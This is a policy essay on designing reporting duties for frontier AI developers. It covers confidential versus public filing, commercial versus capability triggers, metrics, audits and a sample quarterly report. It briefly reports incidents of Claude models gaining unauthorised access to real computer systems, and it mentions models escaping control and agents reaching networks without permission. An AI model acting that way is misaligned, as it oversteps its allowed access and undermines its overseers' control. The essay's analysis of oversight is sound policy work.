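Sending a report only to a regulator solves much of the trade-secret problem. The regulator can see the data without giving it to competitors, and a company that keeps its secret has lost little or no property. But the regulator has to keep the data confidential, and staff who later join a competitor will remember what they read.

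Confidential disclosure to the government also helps with security, but gathering every developer's most dangerous findings in one office makes that office a target for spies. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court noted that California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential lists of charity donors on its website. Accidentally posting instructions for attacking a power grid would be much worse.

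Confidentiality does least to protect a disclosure law when the objection is compelled speech. The donor lists were supposed to go only to the state, but the Supreme Court still struck down the duty to submit them because it burdened the donors' freedom of association. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit went further in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California had required online services to write reports on how their products might harm children and to give those reports to the Attorney General on request. The court held that this duty was probably unconstitutional, even though the reports were confidential, because it made companies form opinions and express them when they might prefer not to.

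A developer could cite the decision on the children's law to challenge SB 53's requirement for confidential summaries of risk from internal use. California would reply that the children's law made companies judge whether other people's speech was harmful, while SB 53 concerns whether an AI model might escape control or help build a weapon. That difference is real, and a court might well accept the argument. Confidential reports of plain facts, such as incidents or computing power, are much safer from legal challenge because governments have long collected such information to regulate.

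When incident reports are confidential, the public has to trust the regulator. If an official decides that an incident was harmless, nobody outside the agency can read the report and disagree. Customers can't use it to choose a safer product, other developers can't learn from the accident, and voters can't tell whether the regulator acted. California and New York plan to publish anonymised annual totals, but these help only a little because a total doesn't show how serious each incident was.

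## How should new reporting duties be designed?

The AI laws now in force let developers write their own safety frameworks and judge which incidents to report. Several groups have proposed stricter duties, but they disagree about which facts developers should report, how often, and who should see them.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

Companies don't already publish what outsiders need, so there is a case for new duties. The best evidence of this gap is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each indicator it satisfies, for example by naming its five main sources of licensed data. Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on their flagship models when asked, and the researchers compiled the other six reports, including Anthropic's.

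| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, got the lowest scores. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

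Companies disclosed least about their training data and compute, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. They published more about test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 points each, shared nothing about their models' risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

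IBM scored 95, so a developer can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models and probably has fewer secrets that rivals want. Five of the largest developers, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. A legal minimum would therefore change disclosure most among the lowest-scoring companies.

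The index gives points for disclosure, so a high score doesn't show that a company's statements are true. It is also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models the index covers, and California's SB 53 took effect later.

### Who would report what, and to whom?

The most detailed plan for regular reports is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It adapts two forms that listed companies file with the SEC: the quarterly 10-Q and the 8-K, which announces major events within four business days. Developers would report to a federal regulator on how much of their research and development is done by AI and how well people oversee it.

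Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adding an item on AI incidents to the SEC's Form 8-K and a standing section on AI to the annual report. They would also make more large private companies report, by counting every investor behind a fund and by capping private fundraising at, for example, $1 billion. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so the new items would apply to it even without the changes for private companies, but OpenAI would report them only if those changes were made.

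Two developers have published their own plans. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would turn the main duties in state laws into federal ones, add annual outside audits, and require a government test of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would run the test but could not block a release.

Anthropic has called for stricter rules over time. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) asked for published safety frameworks, a report with each model, and a statement by the company that it was following its own rules. Anthropic (2026) added regular risk reports, outside evaluators and possible powers to block a dangerous model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded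 in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two go well beyond disclosure, but a government could not enforce a speed limit without reports on how fast a company was progressing.

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes a much smaller duty. A company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, including one still in development. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability.

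The other extreme is near-total research transparency. The leading projects would immediately make public nearly all their code, experiments and training runs, keeping only a few things secret, mainly the model weights and some of the training data. Supporters intend this for a future agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, in which each side would need to see what the other was doing.

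| Proposal | Who reports | When | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Developers that have used 10^26 operations on a model and spent $100 million on training in a year | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | A regulator; the public gets summaries on safety and an annual overview |
| Strauss and colleagues | Listed companies and more of the large private ones | Every year, and soon after a material incident | Investors and the public |
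| OpenAI | Frontier developers, at a threshold left open | Annual audits; incident reports; tests before major releases | The public and the government |
| Anthropic | Developers above 10^25 operations with $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of research spending | Every six months, with major releases, and within 15 days of an incident | The public, with redactions; incident reports go to an agency |
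| FAI | Frontier developers | When a major capability first appears | The public, possibly without the company's name |
| Near-total transparency | All leading projects in both countries | Continuously | Everyone |

### Commercial facts or dangerous capabilities?

The deepest disagreement is over what kind of facts reporting duties should be based on. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue that AI needs "a prospectus", that its risks come from companies competing for customers, and that stories about runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings.

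Part of their case is that courts have spent fifty years working out what "material" means, and auditors, investors and lawyers know how to use the term. Nobody has comparable experience with a threshold for dangerous capability. There is also a precedent in the SEC's requirement, in place since 2023, that listed companies report material cyberattacks on Form 8-K. Strauss and colleagues find that companies now disclose such attacks faster and in a more comparable form.

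A company's accounts contain almost no information about what its models can do. Two developers could report the same $10 billion in research spending on their income statements, even if only one had a model able to help design a virus.

Basing incident reports on business impact could also leave some incidents unreported. Strauss and colleagues would make companies report a failure that has a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If such an incident cost the developer little, its lawyers could conclude that it didn't have to be reported under the new rule. A model used only in-house also has no customers who could be affected. A materiality test leaves out most harm to people who aren't shareholders.

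Companies can fairly object that a duty to report a capability is only as good as the test for it, and that some of the most worrying capabilities have no agreed test. Khan (2026) makes this point about recursive self-improvement in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology as a markup of OpenAI's blueprint. The field cannot yet define recursive self-improvement, so a company can't break a duty to monitor it.

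The two sides' proposals are closer than their slogans. Strauss and colleagues would have companies monitor how often people break through a model's safeguards and treat important changes to those safeguards as possible incidents. ARI bases its reports mainly on auditable records, such as the share of computing power used for work AI does on its own. Such a record concerns the pace of research, which financial accounts don't show, and an inspector can check it against a log.

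Duties to report commercial information are the easiest to enforce, but that information doesn't show whether a model can help make a weapon. A regulator needs test results for that, however imperfect. Commercial duties therefore can't replace duties to report on tests and internal use.

### Fixed dates or event triggers?

If a report is due on a fixed date, such as 15 November, and doesn't arrive, the company has clearly broken the rule. The absence of an incident report is harder to interpret, because nothing may have happened, or the company may have decided that what happened didn't count.

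One drawback of reporting on fixed dates is delay. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 1.8-fold between quarterly reports and 3.2-fold between half-yearly ones. Anthropic concedes that reports every six months may become too rare if progress speeds up. Strauss and colleagues add that fixed dates encourage managers to plan their decisions around the reporting calendar.

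Event-triggered reports arrive sooner than quarterly ones but can miss changes that stay below the threshold. Suppose a company must report within four days if the share of its research compute used by autonomous AI rises by five percentage points in a month. If the share rose by four points every month, it would increase by 48 points in a year without the company ever having to file. Quarterly reports would show the increase, which is a good reason for ARI to require both kinds of report.

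Companies also tend to announce good news. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a small language model to classify those with enough text. It rated 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. These ratings are rough, and most AI news in those years may have been good. But the filings rarely mentioned safety. Many companies used the form's voluntary catch-all item, perhaps because they didn't know where else AI news belonged.

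A law can also require a report when a model shows a certain capability. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a June 2026 bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would do this. A company would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. Such reports could warn officials before any harm occurs. This trigger would also cause more disputes than one such as "someone copied the weights", because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model "materially" speeds up research.

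### Public or confidential filing?

Companies are more candid when they file confidentially, and ARI would keep most of the reporting it proposes confidential. The public would see summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive.

IFP prefers publication because it thinks that companies in both the United States and China probably know most of the general science already, and that the public interest in how far a company has automated its research outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign rivals haven't matched. But it would leave most of this publication voluntary and have legislation deal mainly with risk management. It notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020. The leading companies have since stopped publishing such details, and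 the 2025 index scores give little reason to expect them to resume voluntarily.

Supporters of near-total transparency argue that when only a few officials can see the evidence, most of the experts those officials consult work for the companies being regulated. If the evidence were public, they say, academics and competitors could find mistakes that a small office would miss. Companies would also gain less from racing to find a better algorithm, since rivals would get it immediately.

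Near-total transparency would help anyone running a secret project. Supporters guess, very roughly, that about two-thirds of algorithmic advances would leak under it, compared with about one in seven under the tightest security they consider. They accept that risk because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. They also admit that a company might stop running safety tests that could embarrass it. A country that adopted the policy alone would give away its research and get nothing in return, so the policy makes sense only as part of an agreement with other countries.

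FAI's approach is meant to get some of both benefits by publishing that a new capability exists while letting the government withhold the company's name. This would provide little anonymity, because there are roughly five frontier laboratories by Khan's count, and a reader with no other clues would have about a one-in-five chance of guessing the right one.

### Standard metrics or company judgement?

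Standard metrics let readers compare companies, but they go out of date. In 2025 Anthropic argued against rigid government standards because evaluation methods become obsolete within months. Companies that choose their own metrics can update them faster, but they can also pick the ones that make them look best.

ARI would put the broad categories in the law and leave the detailed measures to a regulator, who can change them. Companies would report figures they can only estimate, such as how many researchers their AI replaces, in addition to auditable ones.

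Companies will learn to game any metric that has consequences. If regulators track the share of AI outputs that a person approves, a company could assign ten people to approve a total of 1,000 outputs a day. Each output would get under five minutes of an eight-hour day, and the company could still report 100% human approval. ARI proposes adding a test of whether the oversight is meaningful, based on whether supervisors can intervene before the work is used, have enough time to assess it properly given its volume and speed, and have enough information to judge it.

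That test is harder to game than a single percentage, but it reintroduces judgement, because an inspector has to decide how many minutes a real assessment takes. Planting errors, as testers do with monitoring systems, would give the inspector firmer evidence. A regulator who replaces a metric that companies have learned to game should also publish the old and new metrics side by side for a few quarters, so that readers can tell whether a sudden improvement comes from the change of method.

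Who writes the metrics also matters. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of self-improvement with developers and others. Khan warns that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law based on benchmarks shaped by industry is in effect an industry regime. Khan accepts that companies must contribute because they have most of the expertise, but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say.

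### Self-reporting or outside assurance?

Self-reporting is cheap and quick, and the company knows most about its own models. Its weakness is that the company chooses what to disclose. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

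An annual audit like the one OpenAI proposes would only partly solve this. Khan points out that the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were fair. The company would also choose and pay the auditor. Anthropic's plan is stronger on both points. An evaluator would read the full risk report, question staff, and state in a published review whether the redactions matter and whether it disagrees with the company's conclusions.

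Companies might still look for lenient evaluators. If one evaluator in five would approve a weak report, a company that can choose its evaluator can always get approval, while a company assigned one at random has a 20% chance. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning evaluators from among those with high ratings, especially when the stakes are high.

The larger problem is that hardly any qualified evaluators exist. Khan asks why a country with about five frontier developers should build a private industry to inspect them when government staff could do the job. ARI reaches a similar answer by stages:

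1. Government examiners inspect every developer.
2. If enough private verifiers qualify, each developer also gets an examination by one that it chooses.
3. Later, a second verifier, chosen by the government, takes over most of the government's examinations.

Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its income from one developer. The government would keep doing some examinations itself so that it could spot careless verifiers.

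The weak point of government assessment is capacity. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was busiest, and suggests a short extension instead. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Khan thinks the hardest part will be paying experts enough to leave the companies.

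### Objections to new duties

Khan's sharpest criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that its duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability depend on "severe risk", which it never defines. The blueprint also leaves "critical safety incident" undefined. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI would presumably reply that state laws already contain definitions and that Congress should start from them.

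That helps, but those definitions missed the Hugging Face break-in. The blueprint would also limit incident reports to "deployed models", which could leave out an unreleased model under test. A list of specific events, such as an agent reaching a network it had no permission to use, would work better. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before the federal definitions and tests were ready, developers could spend years under neither state nor federal rules. Anthropic would let federal law replace state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals.

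Strauss and colleagues cite a count in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their annual reports, and a study that found such passages superficial. Adding another section to the form could produce more boilerplate. The best remedy is to ask for figures and for changes since the last report, because a company can't copy those from a competitor. Anthropic suggests a good standard for risk reports, which is that a reader with only the public version should reach about the same view of the risk as someone who had seen everything.

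**Cost to small firms.** A report that costs $5 million a year to prepare would take 5% of a $100 million training budget, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Thresholds protect most small firms, but Khan notes that a start-up must still pay the cost when it tries to join the leaders. A threshold that includes spending would cover laboratories with no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. ARI's reports would cover a company's automated research as a whole, so developers couldn't avoid them by doing that research with models below the compute threshold.

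Disclosure could push rivals to move faster, for example if they learn that one company has automated half of its research. FAI's rule of disclosing the result but not the method reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because rivals benefit from just knowing that something is possible. The risk is greatest for recent breakthroughs and smallest for facts that rivals could already guess, so delaying disclosure by a few months would remove much of it.

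Companies may also fear that an honest report will be used against them in a lawsuit. ARI's plan would penalise knowingly false statements, protect a developer that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith, and never punish a company just for making a truthful disclosure. It gives no immunity under other laws, so the company would still be liable for what it had done.

### A sample quarterly report

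Here are three entries that an imaginary developer might file for the third quarter of 2027. The numbers are invented.

| | Record | Measurement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | "AI agents working without human direction used 31.2 million of our 240 million research GPU-hours, or 13%." | "Our best internal model completed 132 of 200 research tasks that take an expert one to two days, or 66%." | "We see a 25% chance that agents will use more than half of our research GPU-hours in the third quarter of 2028." |
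| Evidence | Log of computing jobs, checked against the number of chips | Model and task versions, tools, budget, transcripts, and an outside tester's rerun of 50 tasks | Dated internal forecast, its assumptions, and plans for buying chips |
| Uncertainty | 13–15%, because staff couldn't classify 4.8 million hours | 59–73% from the choice of tasks; 71% with ten times the budget | Central estimate 35%, with an 80% chance of a figure between 18% and 65% |
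| Correction | Within four business days of finding an error larger than one percentage point; restate earlier quarters if they are wrong too | If the scoring was faulty, the answers had leaked, or a better setup gives a score above the range | Update every quarter, keep the original, and publish the outcome |

The record needs no statistical error range because the log covers every job. Its uncertainty comes from how jobs are classified. If all the unclassified hours were autonomous work, agents would have used 36 million hours, or 15% of the total. An auditor can check the total against the capacity of the developer's 120,000 GPUs, which is about 265 million hours for the quarter. The company should correct a wrong figure quickly, as it would a mistake in its accounts.

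The company should report the score with two ranges. The first shows how much the score might change with a different set of 200 similar tasks. The second, which matters more for safety, shows how much it might change if the testers try harder. The company should correct the entry if it learns that the score gave a false picture of the model tested. It shouldn't have to do so just because its next model does better, since that is a new measurement.

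The forecast uses the same quantity as the record, so it can be scored against the log a year later. If agents pass the halfway mark, the 25% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56, and if they don't, it gets 0.06. The company should not be penalized for an honest forecast that turns out wrong, because it would then give vague forecasts or none. A penalty should apply if the company reported 25% when its internal forecast was 60%.

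The three entries could also go to different readers. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would receive the record confidentially in the quarterly filing. Under Anthropic's plan, the test result would probably appear in a public report, because it concerns a risk that the framework covers. The forecast is the entry most open to a free-speech challenge in the United States.
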